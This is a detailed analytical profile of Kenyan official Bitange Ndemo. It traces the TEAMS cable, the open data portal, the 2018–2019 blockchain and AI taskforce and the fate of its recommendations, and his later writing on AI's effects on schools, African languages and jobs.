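# Bitange Ndemo on AI Policy and Technology Governance in Africa

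## Ndemo's career to 2018: the undersea cable and open government data

Bitange Ndemo is a Kenyan professor of entrepreneurship at the University of Nairobi. From 2005 to 2013 he ran Kenya's Ministry of Information and Communications as its most senior civil servant. In those years the country got its first undersea internet cables and a public website for government data. He later chaired a government taskforce on blockchain and artificial intelligence (AI), and then served as ambassador to Belgium and the European Union.

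People in Kenya listen to his opinions on AI largely because of that record, since he has run the ministry that would have to carry out much of what he now recommends. According to *Bitange Ndemo, Ph.D*, an undated biography on the website of the non-profit data.org, he writes two weekly columns, in Business Daily and on Nation's website, and has sat on expert panels on AI at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

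### Posts and dates

Ndemo trained in business, earning a first degree in finance at the University of Minnesota, an MBA at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota and a doctorate at the University of Sheffield. At the University of Nairobi, he studies what information technology does for small and medium firms.

In 2005, under President Mwai Kibaki, Ndemo became Permanent Secretary of the communications ministry. A Permanent Secretary (now called a Principal Secretary) was the civil servant who ran a Kenyan ministry under its minister. Someone in that post could propose a project and push it along, but large decisions needed the minister and often the president, which matters when assigning credit. Ndemo left the ministry in 2013, the year Kibaki's presidency ended, and went back to teaching.

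President Uhuru Kenyatta nominated Ndemo as ambassador in Brussels in 2022, and members of parliament questioned him on 16 May. According to The Star's *You are too qualified for ambassador job, MPs tell Bitange Ndemo* (2022), their main worry was that Kenya would be wasting his talent. One asked why anyone would send an academic of his standing to "go and sit in the office". Ndemo answered that he had written more than 5,000 articles trying to bring about changes but had not been heeded, and that the post would give him "a platform that writing could not give me". He promised to resign from his boards and stop consulting. Nation reported that the National Assembly then approved him.

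His start date is less clear. EEAS's *Diplomatic List* (2024), the EU diplomatic service's register of foreign envoys, lists him as taking up his duties on 28 July 2023, more than a year after the hearing. The ambassadors of Kyrgyzstan, Malawi and Mali have the same date, so it probably marks a joint ceremony for presenting credentials rather than his arrival in Brussels.

As of December 2026, Ndemo no longer heads the embassy. On 21 January 2026, President William Ruto's office announced that Joash Maangi, then Kenya's envoy in Uganda, would replace him. Olage (2026), in *Ruto Approves New Ambassadorial Reassignments to Uganda and Belgium*, attributes the change to the routine end of envoys' terms. Nation's *Ruto shuffles envoys to Uganda, UNON and makes new postings* counts Ndemo among the Kenyatta appointees who survived Ruto's purge and describes him as "serving beyond the four years".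 The claim about four years cannot be right, because less than four years passed between his vetting and the naming of his successor.

The handover was slow. EEAS's *Diplomatic List* (2026), last updated on 7 August, lists a deputy, Daniel Tanui, as chargé d'affaires, or acting head of the Kenyan mission, from 11 April. By 13 October Maangi was in place and meeting his Tanzanian and Ugandan colleagues, according to the Embassy of Tanzania in Brussels' *Tanzania, Uganda and Kenya Strengthen Diplomatic Cooperation in Brussels*. Biographies that still call Ndemo the ambassador, including data.org's, are out of date. He has kept the courtesy title, but Capital FM's *Over-regulation threatens Kenya’s digital finance ambitions, Ndemo* (2026) introduced him in June simply as a Nairobi professor of entrepreneurship.

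### The TEAMS cable

Ndemo's reputation rests mainly on an undersea cable called TEAMS (The East African Marine System). In 2026 he told its story on a panel at GITEX Kenya, a technology summit, as a lesson for governments now thinking about AI. Raikundalia (2026) retold it soon afterwards in *Africa’s AI Crossroads*, an opinion piece in praise of acting fast. Sheena Raikundalia is a former country director of the UK-Kenya Tech Hub, a British government programme. Much of the detail therefore comes from a man describing his own success, retold by a sympathetic writer. The account is still useful because parts of it can be checked against the known history of the cables.

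Before 2009, Raikundalia writes, no undersea fibre-optic cable served the East African coast. Kenya's international traffic went by satellite, and capacity cost between $3,500 and $7,500 a month per "megabyte" (presumably megabit per second, the unit in which capacity is sold). The World Bank backed a regional consortium spanning 23 nations to lay the Eastern Africa Submarine Cable System (EASSy), but three years of meetings produced no cable.

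Besides the delay, Kenya's government disliked the ownership model that South Africa favoured for EASSy, and suspected South Africa of trying to control the cable. In November 2006 it decided to build its own cable with Etisalat, the telecommunications company of the United Arab Emirates. According to Raikundalia, Kibaki and Mutahi Kagwe, the communications minister, backed Ndemo. The Kenyans flew to the Emirates and negotiated directly. She adds that satellite operators, whose profits depended on there being no cable, sent them death threats, but she names no company and gives no details.

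The resulting cable runs about 4,500 kilometres from Mombasa to Fujairah in the Emirates and landed at Mombasa in June 2009. Raikundalia puts 85 percent of it "in Kenyan hands". The owners were the Kenyan government, private investors and Etisalat, so that figure, if correct, must combine the government's stake with those of private companies. Kenya secured a controlling national share in a commercial venture, which answers the complaint about South African control.

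In Raikundalia's telling of Ndemo's story, prices then fell from $3,500 a month, the bottom of the earlier range, to roughly $400, a drop of almost nine tenths. She cites no tariff or regulator's data for either number, so the size of the fall is better treated as Ndemo's estimate. The fall itself is not in doubt, because a fibre cable carries far more traffic than a satellite link, at a much lower cost per unit.

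The dates of the rival cables help show how much of it was due to Kenya's going alone. SEACOM, a privately financed cable running up the coast from South Africa, opened for service in July 2009, one month after TEAMS came ashore. EASSy went into service on 16 July 2010. Going by these dates, Kenya would have had a fibre connection within weeks even if it had never signed with Etisalat, and a second one a year later. Raikundalia suggests that waiting for consensus might have delayed Kenya by years, but she compares TEAMS only with EASSy, not with SEACOM.

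However, nobody in Nairobi could have known in November 2006 that SEACOM would be finished on time, or at all. Kenya's defection may also have hurried the others along, in which case the dates above understate what it achieved; this is plausible but would be hard to show. Two cables under different owners are also better than one, both for prices and when a ship's anchor cuts a line. TEAMS was therefore a sensible insurance policy that also gave Kenyans a stake and a say, but these points don't make it the single decision that brought East Africa online.

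Kenya stayed more involved in the regional project than the story implies. Raikundalia describes Kenya withdrawing from the regional protocol, but the government remained committed to EASSy after striking its own deal, and the finished EASSy also lands at Mombasa. Kenya in effect pursued both routes, so any lesson drawn from the case about acting alone or together should not treat it as a clean break.

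Raikundalia also overstates two of the cable's benefits. She reports that the price of a phone call fell from between 35 and 50 Kenyan shillings a minute in 2008 to single digits once TEAMS had landed. But calls between Kenyan mobile phones do not travel through an undersea cable, and their price depends far more on competition between the operators and on what they charge to connect each other's calls. She lists M-Pesa, Safaricom's mobile money service, among the things that "followed", but it launched in March 2007, more than two years before the cable landed, and worked on basic handsets without an internet connection. A short biography on platform.coop credits Ndemo with having "helped enable" M-Pesa, which is more plausible because he was Permanent Secretary when it launched. The same biography links him with Safaricom's board, which is relevant when he speaks about the telecommunications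 industry.

Once the cable was ashore, Raikundalia writes, Ndemo lay awake fearing that nobody would use it and that critics would call it a white elephant. To create demand, he pressed the World Bank to subsidise broadband for every Kenyan university and lobbied for laptops for students. He also wanted Kenyans to find something useful online, so he looked to the government's own files for material.

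### The Kenya Open Data Initiative

Open data is government data that anyone may use and republish. Supporters usually argue that the state has already paid to collect the data, and that journalists, researchers and firms will find uses for it that officials would not. Kenya's constitution of August 2010 also supported the idea by giving every citizen a right of access to information held by the state, although Parliament did not pass an Access to Information Act until 2016.

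Kibaki launched the Kenya Open Data Initiative in July 2011. Its website included results of the 2009 census, figures on public spending, and information on schools and health facilities. Much of this already existed on paper or in files that ministries did not share. The initiative was useful because it put the information in one place, in a form that a computer could sort and map. data.org's biography of Ndemo similarly describes his interest as making complex data understandable to ordinary citizens, particularly through charts and maps.

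The portal's data was stored on servers in San Francisco. Raikundalia writes that the project required this but does not explain why. The likely reason is that the portal ran on software from Socrata, an American company that hosted such sites for governments, so Kenya did not have to build and maintain its own system. This let Kenya start quickly, but it left a Kenyan public resource dependent on a foreign supplier.

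It was also, in Raikundalia's words, "a direct violation of a British colonial statute" that was still in force. She does not name the statute, and it is unclear what it forbade. Kenya's Official Secrets Act is the obvious candidate, but it dates from 1968, five years after independence, so "colonial" would describe its origins rather than its date. A secrecy law would have been an obstacle to open data itself, wherever the server was. A requirement to keep public records inside the country would have ruled out only the San Francisco server, and the conflict would then be an early form of the argument over where African data should be stored.

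Ndemo went to President Kibaki for protection. According to Raikundalia, he reminded Kibaki that he had never let him down and promised that with this project "I will build you a legacy". Kibaki agreed, and Ndemo went ahead without waiting for Parliament to repeal the old law. Relying on the president's protection gets a portal online quickly but makes it harder to keep going, because a ministry with no legal duty to publish can stop sending data as soon as the project's patron leaves office. Both Kibaki and Ndemo had left office by the end of 2013.

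Ndemo's retold account does not settle whether that happened. It gives no figures for visitors or downloads, no example of a decision that the data changed, and no information on how often ministries updated their files. Updates matter because a site full of 2009 census tables loses value each year that nobody adds to it. The platform.coop biography calls the initiative pioneering, which is fair as a description of the launch. There is at least a roughly remembered price for the cable, but the only evidence so far about the portal is that it opened.

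Back at the university, Ndemo wrote about the industry that had grown up around these projects. He and the researcher Tim Weiss edited *Digital Kenya: An Entrepreneurial Revolution in the Making* (2017), a collection of essays on the country's technology firms and conversations with people who work in them. In February 2018 the government appointed him to chair its taskforce on distributed ledgers and artificial intelligence.

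## Kenya's blockchain and AI taskforce, 2018–2019, and what became of its report

Joe Mucheru, the Cabinet Secretary (minister) for ICT, appointed the taskforce on 28 February 2018. According to Baraka FM's *Bitange Ndemo to head digital technologies taskforce at ICT ministry* (2018), he asked it in an official gazette notice to explore technologies with "great potential to transform Kenya's economy", such as distributed ledgers.

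A distributed ledger is a record that many computers keep in matching copies. Blockchain, the best-known kind, groups entries into blocks, and each block includes a short code computed from the contents of the previous one. Altering an old entry changes that code, so the later blocks no longer fit and the altered copy no longer matches the others. To hide the change, someone would have to rewrite all the later blocks and persuade most of the other record-keepers to accept the new version.

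The case for using blockchain in government depends on separate bodies holding the copies of the records. John Walubengo, a computing lecturer who sat on the taskforce, argued this in Nation's *Kenya blockchain report a welcome move*. He wrote that an ordinary ministry database is at the mercy of the ministry's ICT director, and that sometimes a technician can commit fraud without the director noticing. If several independent bodies have to agree on each change, bribing one person is no longer enough to alter a record.

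### A three-month job

Mucheru gave the team three months. He wanted a fifteen-year roadmap that began with advice for the next five years and set further milestones in 2027 and 2032, according to Abacus' *Bitange Ndemo to head task force on block chain and artificial*. The Abacus article gives the taskforce ten members, while CoinJournal's *Kenyan Government Forms Blockchain Taskforce* gives it eleven, perhaps because one count leaves out the chairman. Korir (2019), writing for the ministry on the day of the handover, names thirteen people besides Ndemo, including Walubengo and Juliana Rotich, a co-founder of the Nairobi technology hub iHub.

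Accounts also differ on how much evidence the taskforce received. Michael Onyango, another member, told a university audience in November 2018 that it had received about 150 presentations and that about 90 people had come to see it. *Blockchain taskforce ready with report* (Kondo, 2018) quotes him as saying that a 192-page report was ready and that the team had asked Mucheru for an appointment to hand it over. Citizen Digital's *Blockchain taskforce mulls regulated digital currency* later put the number of presenters at over 200. Many of them probably had products or services to sell. At the handover, Mucheru described the proposals as "recommendations that have come from the industry", according to Techweez (2019).

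The appointment took eight months to arrive. On 1 April 2019 Ali Hussein, a consultant, used the mailing list of KICTANet, a Kenyan ICT policy group, to ask Ndemo for an update. Kivuva (2019), in *Blockchain Taskforce Report*, listed the report among six documents on which the community was awaiting action. "I have been sued for not releasing the report," Mucheru said when he received it on 25 July 2019, according to Nation's *Blockchain technology can help Kenya win graft war*. By then it was almost fourteen months late and had shrunk to 123 pages. Neither Mucheru nor Ndemo seems to have explained the delay publicly. The hearings and the writing account for only part of it, since the draft existed in November.

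### The main recommendations

The report, *Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya: Exploration and Analysis*, made twelve recommendations. Business Daily summarised them a week later in *Charting the way forward in Kenya's Blockchain adoption*. Most of the recommendations start from corruption, which the taskforce saw as the main obstacle to Kenya's development.

The first step for land was to computerise every record in the country. The government would then revise the two main land registration laws and write guidelines for electronic titles. A blockchain would make each transaction visible. Mucheru thought borrowers would benefit too, because someone who had pledged a title deed to one bank could switch to another with a better interest rate without repeating the paperwork, as the first bank would pass the information on.

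The taskforce proposed that the electoral commission try blockchain tallying first in elections for county assemblies, the lowest elected bodies, and extend it to the presidential vote once people trusted it. Ndemo explained that parties would receive the results as they came in, so they would know the winner before the announcement and have less to dispute. Mucheru hoped for an electronic election in 2022 with a result by midnight.

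The national payment gateway was to be a single hub for all digital payments, run jointly by the state and private firms. Ndemo said at the handover that cash machines, banks and mobile money would all connect to it, making transactions cheaper. The idea is sensible, and the taskforce had a model in India, but it hardly needs a blockchain, because a central point for all payments is close to the opposite of a distributed ledger.

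The taskforce also wanted the Central Bank of Kenya to issue a digital currency. In the abridged report that Citizen Digital saw, the currency would be legal tender with a fixed face value, open to everyone, and the bank would introduce it gradually through pilots. Walubengo described a more modest plan in which the central bank would exchange digital tokens with retail banks, which would not give ordinary Kenyans a new kind of money.

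Ndemo had the public version in mind. He told Citizen Digital that digital money "is the same as cash" and praised it for being traceable, since a record that "Ndemo paid so and so" would help against corruption. Cash leaves no such record, which makes it useful for bribes but also keeps honest people's spending private. According to CGTN Africa, the taskforce wanted to tie the currency to each person's digital identity, which would remove nearly all of that privacy.

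The taskforce's strangest proposal was for Kenya to hold an initial coin offering (ICO), in which an issuer raises money by selling newly created digital tokens to the public. Ogundeji (2019), in *Kenya mulls over ICOs for citizens*, quotes the taskforce as saying that Kenya should issue "an infrastructure coin", and that governments could use ICOs to "minimise foreign debt". The taskforce said "the utility of local resources" would back the coins, which leaves unclear whether the state would repay buyers. If it promised to, the coin would in effect be a government bond, and Kenya had been selling small bonds by mobile phone since 2017. Without that promise, buyers would be gambling on the resale price.

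Farmers would receive subsidies as an "Agri-token" linked to their identity number, so that fertiliser meant for smallholders could not end up with traders. Among the smaller schemes, South Africa Today lists a digital locker for every citizen's documents and a health token to reward healthy living.

The taskforce proposed a regulatory sandbox, which would let financial technology firms test new products under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed. According to *Old Cracks, New Tech* (Nyabola, 2021), a study for the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance, the sandbox would also have suspended laws that might prohibit some uses of AI. Citizen TV's *Cryptocurrency plan will radically transform Kenya's monetary system* notes that the Capital Markets Authority had already opened a sandbox earlier in 2019. It covered every kind of financial technology except crypto-assets, the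 products that the taskforce was keenest on.

### How much of it was about AI

The taskforce's report contains little about AI, despite the taskforce's name. Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenyan writer, gives the closest published reading of the report and concludes that the taskforce saw far more use for distributed ledgers than for AI. Most of the passages on AI that she cites fall between pages 39 and 46. BitKE, a Kenyan cryptocurrency news site, printed one-line versions of all twelve recommendations, and none mentions AI as the means of carrying it out, though a cryptocurrency site had its own reasons for stressing blockchain.

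The taskforce's discussion of AI was cautious and fairly conventional. It expected AI to speed up triage in hospitals, predict droughts and pest attacks, warn of machine failures in factories and help to value property. Its two Kenyan examples were private companies. Twiga Foods, which supplies produce to small shops, used AI and blockchain to track goods and judge who should get credit, and M-Shule adapted mobile phone lessons to each pupil.

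The taskforce's warnings have aged better. It warned of state surveillance, biased systems, AI in weapons such as drones, and mass unemployment, particularly in the civil service. It also said that because local data was scarce, many systems had been trained on data from countries unlike Kenya and could fail in Kenya. As remedies, it proposed local research and a national "brains trust" to advise the ministry on AI developments abroad.

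Nyabola's main complaint is that these warnings did not shape the plans. The taskforce listed privacy as a risk, yet it wanted the state to collect data on everyone and named profit as one of the aims. She also found the definition of AI unclear and the plan for carrying out the recommendations vague. Her criticism of the plan matters more, given what happened later.

### False entries and the Sierra Leone election

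If a land officer takes a bribe and registers a public plot in the name of a politician's cousin, a blockchain will preserve the false entry. In 2004 a government commission under the lawyer Paul Ndung'u found that Kenyan officials had illegally handed out public land on a large scale, and many of the resulting deeds were genuine documents issued by the proper office. Computerising the existing records, as the taskforce proposed, would copy those titles into the new system and make them look more legitimate.

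Ndemo's own example has the same problem. He told Citizen Digital that the state built Umoja, a Nairobi estate, for poor people, but the rich ended up with it and rented it back to them. He argued that if every citizen had a trusted identity, nobody could tamper with such an allocation. That would stop an official from quietly swapping names on the list, but not from entering the wrong names to begin with, and a poor family could still sell.

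Ledgers help against one kind of fraud, which is changing or deleting an honest entry afterwards. Files do go missing in Kenya, and Walubengo's argument about the ICT director is sound if bodies outside the ministry keep copies. If one ministry runs all the computers, its director could still change or delete records. Peter Dole, who had an interest in the matter because his company ran a blockchain land listing, told Ogundeji that the taskforce's plans had "an element of centralisation".

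The evidence on elections was weaker still. The taskforce said that Sierra Leone had become the first country to count a presidential vote with blockchain in 2018, "alongside the normal process". But on 18 March 2018, more than a year before the taskforce's report, Sierra Leone's electoral commission quoted its chairman, Mohamed Conteh, as saying that it had not used blockchain "in any part of the electoral process", according to The Next Web. In a second statement, reproduced in *World's First Blockchain-Powered Election Fails to Materialize in Sierra Leone*, the commission said it tallied the results in its own database, which dated from 2012.

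The story came from Agora, a Swiss company accredited as an election observer. Quartz, which had carried the story, explained in its correction that Agora's people had typed in the results that polling officials announced at 280 polling centres in one district. New America's *Sierra Leone Did Not Hold the World's First 'Blockchain Election'* traced the headlines to the company's press release. The taskforce's phrase "alongside the normal process" is partly accurate, since Agora did run a parallel count, but it did so as a private observer and in only one district. The taskforce also wrote "last year", which suggests that it wrote or revised the sentence in 2019, long after the correction.

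Agora's count also illustrates the false-entry problem. Sierra Leoneans vote on paper and officials count the ballots by hand, so votes were entered on the ledger only after the stage at which most cheating or miscounting would happen. The French broadcaster RFI reportedly found that Agora's figures did not match the commission's. Neither the mismatch nor the blockchain could show whose figures were wrong.

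### The recommendations by 2026

Mucheru promised to publish the report for comment, take it to parliament and support its recommendations fully. He had little power to carry out most of them himself, because Kenya's constitution makes the central bank and the electoral commission independent of ministers, and another ministry is responsible for land. Ndemo, as the taskforce's chairman, could only advise. On the TEAMS cable project, he had run the responsible ministry and had the president's support.

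There was little progress after a year. In Nation's *Is Kenya's blockchain and AI dream dead?* (2020), Walubengo saw very little movement on putting assets such as land on a blockchain. He suspected that some of the officials who would have to approve the new systems were profiting from the old ones. AI was doing better, but only in private firms. Walubengo, who was a member of the taskforce, reluctantly gave the whole effort 50 per cent, which looks generous. In *Government Indifference Hampering Kenya's Crypto Landscape* (2024), he wrote more bluntly that after the report "everything went quiet" on the government's side.

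Nyabola found in 2021 that the government had begun to carry out only one recommendation, the single identity database called Huduma Namba. The government had announced the registration drive in February 2019, five months before the taskforce handed over its report, so the idea did not come from the taskforce. Minority groups sued over the scheme, and Nyabola credits their lawsuit, not the taskforce, with pushing the state to pass the Data Protection Act in 2019. Kivuva's list that April had already included a data protection bill as a separate item. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2026) counts the Act among Kenya's real advances. The Act soon hindered the identity scheme. On 14 October 2021 the High Court ruled against Mucheru because the government had issued Huduma cards without first assessing the risks to people's data (judgment reproduced by Citizenship Rights in Africa).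 President Ruto's government later replaced the scheme with another, Maisha Namba.

The central bank opposed a digital currency in 2019. It published a discussion paper on one in 2022, and in June 2023 it concluded that a digital currency was not a compelling priority for the short to medium term. Nothing here suggests that the taskforce changed the bank's mind. The payment gateway became less necessary as the industry connected its own systems. Kenyan banks had shared a transfer service, Pesalink, since 2017, and in 2022 the mobile money companies opened their merchants' tills to each other's customers.

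**Crypto-assets.** Kenya has not issued an infrastructure coin to fund roads. Its crypto law, the Virtual Asset Service Providers Act of 2025, covers the licensing of private exchanges instead. In Walubengo's account, the subject returned to public attention because of Worldcoin, a project that in 2023 offered Kenyans cryptocurrency worth over $50 for scans of their irises. Implementation of the Act has been slow. After it passed, CoinGeek's *Crypto ATMs grow in Kenya, regulators warn of unlicensed ops* reported that the central bank had yet to license anyone, and in February 2026 regulators were still working on the framework, according to allAfrica's *Regulatory Fog Risks Undermining Kenya's Crypto Breakthrough*.

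Kenyans voted on paper in August 2022, and the presidential result took six days. The electoral commission posted images of polling-station result forms online so that parties and newspapers could add up the votes themselves. This gave the public much of what Ndemo had wanted from a blockchain, using an ordinary website. The losing side still challenged the result in the Supreme Court. Kenya's next general election is due in August 2027, the first of the roadmap's later milestones.

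**Land and farm subsidies.** In 2021 the lands ministry opened an online registry, Ardhisasa, starting with Nairobi. This resembles the taskforce's first step, but governments had already been trying to computerise land records for years. The state also began sending farmers electronic vouchers for subsidised fertiliser, which serve the same purpose as the Agri-token. In 2024 some of the fertiliser sold under the programme turned out to be fake. A token would have recorded the delivery of those bags without detecting the fake fertiliser. Blockchain still has supporters in farming, and *Blockchain in Agriculture* (2025), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, covers its use in Kenya for checking seeds and fertiliser and for credit and insurance.

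The Communications Authority now runs a sandbox too. Digital Watch's *The Kenya National Digital Master Plan 2022-2032* describes a plan with several of the taskforce's themes, including a unified digital identity and the use of AI and blockchain. The closest thing to a successor is the National AI Strategy 2025–2030. According to the summary in the OECD's *Emerging Digital Technologies for Kenya*, the strategy aims to make Kenya a regional leader in AI research and use, and its priorities include infrastructure, data, training, investment and ethics. The OECD's directory lists both the taskforce and the strategy but does not link them. The emphasis has shifted from blockchain to AI, and the summary does not mention blockchain. Like the 2019 report, the strategy has no legal force. The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 later proposed binding rules.

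The taskforce had some reach outside Kenya. AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, lists Ndemo and Walubengo among the reviewers of an expert panel's report. But OECD's *Blockchain adoption in Africa* (2023) concluded that blockchain adoption across the continent could be considered below early expectations, so Kenya's inaction was not unusual.

Ndemo continued to promote blockchain. In February 2020 he compared it to the early internet and predicted in Nation's *Inside Kenya's blockchain ecosystem* that "eventually every sector will adopt it". In October 2021 he discussed what the taskforce had achieved in a television interview, CNBC Africa's *Bitange Ndemo on why Africa should move quickly in adopting blockchain technologies* (2021). A few months earlier, he had asked KICTANet's members to comment on an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems. One member, James Mbugua, asked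 why Kenyans should contribute to "European frameworks" when nobody had told them what their own taskforce had found. Ndemo (2021) replied with a link to the report.

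## Columns and speeches as ambassador in Brussels: education, languages, jobs and Europe

As ambassador in Brussels, Ndemo kept writing for readers in Kenya, and AI became one of his regular subjects. He was more hopeful about it than the taskforce he had led, which warned in 2019 of mass unemployment and of systems trained on data from countries unlike Kenya. He now wrote that AI could repair African schools and revive African languages, and he expected it to create jobs.

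### ChatGPT and schools

"Student homework is dead," Ndemo wrote in *How AI is changing education Sector*, a column for Business Daily. He blamed ChatGPT, which he called "a new chatbot by Microsoft", though it was made by OpenAI, in which Microsoft was a large investor. The column is undated, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the word "new" suggests early 2023. The note at the end gives the writer's post but not his name, in the same words that a later column uses for Ndemo. If that date is right, he was working in Brussels some months before his official start in July 2023.

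ChatGPT could already write an essay or work on a maths problem, so Ndemo wanted teachers to make discussion in the pupils' own languages their main method, to encourage critical thinking. Discussion is harder to hand over to a chatbot, because a pupil who has only copied an answer will struggle with a follow-up question. But it also needs small groups, and Ndemo does not mention class sizes. Classes of fifty or sixty are common in Kenya's public schools, and most pupils in a class that large would spend a discussion listening.

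His best example is the question of who discovered Mount Kenya. He predicted that ChatGPT would name Ludwig Krapf, the German missionary who in 1849 became the first European to report seeing it. Many Africans would name the Agĩkũyũ, the people who live around the mountain. Ndemo wrote that if teachers preferred that answer and most online content came to reflect it, the chatbot might reply that people disagree.

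He thought that ChatGPT took its answers from search engines, but the early version could not search the web. It composed each answer word by word, using statistical patterns in the text on which OpenAI had trained it. His conclusion was still mostly right. A model trained on thousands of pages that credit Krapf will tend to credit him too. New pages can change the answer when a developer trains the next model on them, or when the chatbot looks them up, as many chatbots now can. The answer also depends on more than the number of pages, because developers adjust their models after this training using people's judgments of good and bad answers. But a community that publishes nothing online leaves others to describe it, so Ndemo's advice that teachers should put local material on the internet was sound. He later returned to the question of who should profit from such material.

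Ndemo also wanted governments to treat electricity, broadband and a laptop or tablet for each learner as part of school infrastructure, which in poorer countries usually means buildings, furniture and equipment. This continued the campaign he began after the TEAMS cable landed, when he lobbied for university broadband and student laptops. UNDP's *Africa’s AI Moment* reports that half of Africans lack reliable electricity. Mwanaspoti's *Surviving machine age*, a column by the managing director of the Kenyan training institute eMobilis, adds that about 37 percent of Africans used the internet in 2023 and that many Kenyan phones are too basic for demanding AI applications.

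To pay for it, Ndemo suggested tax breaks for telecommunications companies, which would extend their coverage to the whole country, and microgrids, which are small local electricity networks. The tax breaks look like the weaker idea. Companies stay out of remote districts because too few people there can pay for service to be profitable, and a lower tax on profits would do little to change that. Paying companies directly for each school they connect would probably work better. Devices alone also don't guarantee learning. From 2016 Kenya's government sent roughly a million tablets and laptops to primary schools, and Ndemo does not discuss what pupils gained from them.

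He ended with the hope that AI "might be the medicine the continent needs" for its problems in education. He offered no evidence for this, and the effect probably depends on how pupils use the tools. A chatbot may help a pupil learn by explaining a step or setting practice questions, but it probably teaches very little if it writes the whole essay, which was Ndemo's own worry about homework. African schools are still trying such tools out. The World Bank's *The future is Africa* lists adaptive learning programmes in Côte d'Ivoire, The Gambia and Mali and WhatsApp tutors in Ghana, and describes such pilots as helping to build the evidence for wider use.

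### African languages

Ndemo supported teaching in local languages partly for political reasons. He argued that colonial powers suppressed African languages in favour of European ones to separate thought from speech, and that AI now offered a way to begin "decolonizing education". He also wrote, citing studies he did not name, that children think better when they learn in their mother tongue.

Ndemo took Belgium and the European Parliament as models, pointing out that Belgian pupils learn in their own languages and that the Parliament works in 24. Neither is much like Kenya. Belgium has three official languages, and each is shared with a larger neighbouring country that also produces textbooks and software in it. The Parliament employs many human translators and interpreters. Kenya has more than forty languages, several with very little in print, and Ndemo hoped software would fill this gap.

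Ndemo (2024) set out the idea more fully a year or so later, in *Harnessing power of AI to unlock Africa’s linguistic diversity*. He starts from the facts that Africa has more than 2,000 languages and that many children learn in a language they do not speak fluently. Natural language processing, the branch of AI that analyses and produces human language, could translate for them, turn speech into text and answer their questions. Adults could find information in their own languages. Firms could then sell products in those languages, including stories and music, and turn what he called "the language adventure" into a business.

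His evidence came from India, through a Medium article by Navkiran Singh. He reported that Indians were using such tools to interpret sign language, read text aloud and digitise old manuscripts. These are real uses, but they offer only limited encouragement for Africa. The story generators Ndemo mentions worked in English, and he wrote only that Indian children might "one day" use them in their own languages. India's largest languages also have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers, which gives companies a reason to invest that they lack for most of Africa's 2,000 languages.

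Ndemo identified data as the main obstacle. A language model needs a great deal of text, and languages that are mostly spoken have little. One of his remedies was to have AI create and update the missing language resources. This can work up to a point. Software could, for example, transcribe years of local radio far faster than people could. But a model that is poor at a language will make mistakes, and a second model trained on its output will learn them. Fluent speakers therefore have to check the output, and somebody has to pay them. A company might pay for this in Swahili, but for a language with fifty thousand speakers, a government, a university or a donor would probably have to, which doesn't fit well with the idea of language as a business.

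Tests published in 2024 and 2025 generally found that AI models were weaker in African languages than in English, with Swahili among the better served. Models have improved a great deal since then, and as of late 2026 it is unclear how much of the gap remains, especially for small languages. Limbourg's report on a Brussels conference of October 2025, *AI for social good and Africa's strategic choices*, says health tools in Africa were still mostly in English. Abdulrazak makes the same demand as Ndemo in *Kenya must build AI that speaks its languages and serves its people*, an article on a Kenyan government website. A chatbot that can hold a conversation in Kikuyu is only part of what Ndemo wanted, since a school would still need lessons that match the curriculum and a teacher willing to use them.

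### Will AI create jobs?

In the language article, Ndemo wrote that new products built on African art, music and literature would create jobs and so "allay the fears of pessimists that AI destroys jobs". He gave no figures and named no firm that had hired anyone. He had already addressed the subject in *The Role of Generative AI in African Economic Growth and Development* (2023), his keynote at a Microsoft workshop on AI and the future of work in Africa.

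Ndemo offered some history in *Capacity Building in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in April 2024. His LinkedIn article *Fostering Innovation and Capacity Building in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which has the same opening, dates the first commercial AI to the late 1970s and describes the fear that robots would wipe out jobs. Instead, Ndemo argued, robots raised productivity and helped make many countries rich, including the newly industrialised economies of Asia. But most factory robots of that period repeated fixed movements and had little to do with AI. The larger problem with the comparison is that those countries built factories and exported what they made, so their workers could move into other jobs in a growing industry. Kenya has a much smaller manufacturing sector, and the tasks that AI can now do are mostly in offices.

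Ndemo gave the most developed version of this argument in December 2025, in *Africa must stop fragmenting its future in AI*, a column on the website of Africa Solutions Media Hub (2025), an organisation that promotes philanthropy. He compared the fear of AI to the panic over the Y2K bug, a fault in how older computers stored dates, which people expected to crash banks and power grids on 1 January 2000. "The systems were updated, and life continued as usual," he wrote. Y2K was never a threat to employment, though. The repairs also took years of expensive work by people who had taken the warnings seriously, so the comparison may be a reason to take warnings about AI seriously too.

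Ndemo's example of the post office is better. He argued that African postal services treated email as the death of the letter and collapsed, while American companies reinvented delivery and built giants such as Amazon. Amazon began as an online bookshop, so it is not quite a case of a delivery firm reinventing itself. His point, though, is that the same technology destroyed work in one place and created it in another, and that Africa "lost an entire industry's future". That is close to a pessimist's view, and Ndemo accepted that "transitions are uneven" and that people who resist or misunderstand a technology may fall permanently behind. In the school column he had also warned that teachers who did not keep learning could lose their jobs.

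Recent estimates for Kenya and for Africa are consistent with both views. In *The AI Time Bomb*, written for the think tank ODI Global, Lemma (2025) estimates that 2.5 million Kenyan jobs are at risk. The figure covers people whose work is highly or significantly exposed to generative AI, meaning that software could do a good part of their tasks. It is not a forecast of dismissals. The most vulnerable are about 400,000 clerical and office workers, such as bookkeepers and payroll clerks. They mostly live in cities, earn more than the typical Kenyan and have the jobs that educated young people hope to get.

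*The State of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Africa* (Jain, 2026) reports an optimistic estimate from the African Development Bank that AI could create 40 million jobs in Africa by 2035 and add up to $1 trillion to the continent's output. On a less favourable path, the bank expects $250 billion. The outcome depends heavily on what governments and companies do in the next few years. The forecast also does not show that the new jobs will go to the people who lose the old ones. A payroll clerk in Nairobi, for example, may not have the skills to work for a company making Yoruba music software.

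Most Africans do neither kind of work. Lemma notes that many are farmers, drivers or traders, and CSIS's *AI Strategies and the Informal Economy* treats how to reach informal workers as a critical question for national AI plans. Ndemo's examples of new work, in software and the creative industries, would directly employ few of these people. He could reply that better advice on crops or cheaper credit would raise their incomes even if they kept the same jobs. That claim about productivity is plausible but needs its own evidence.

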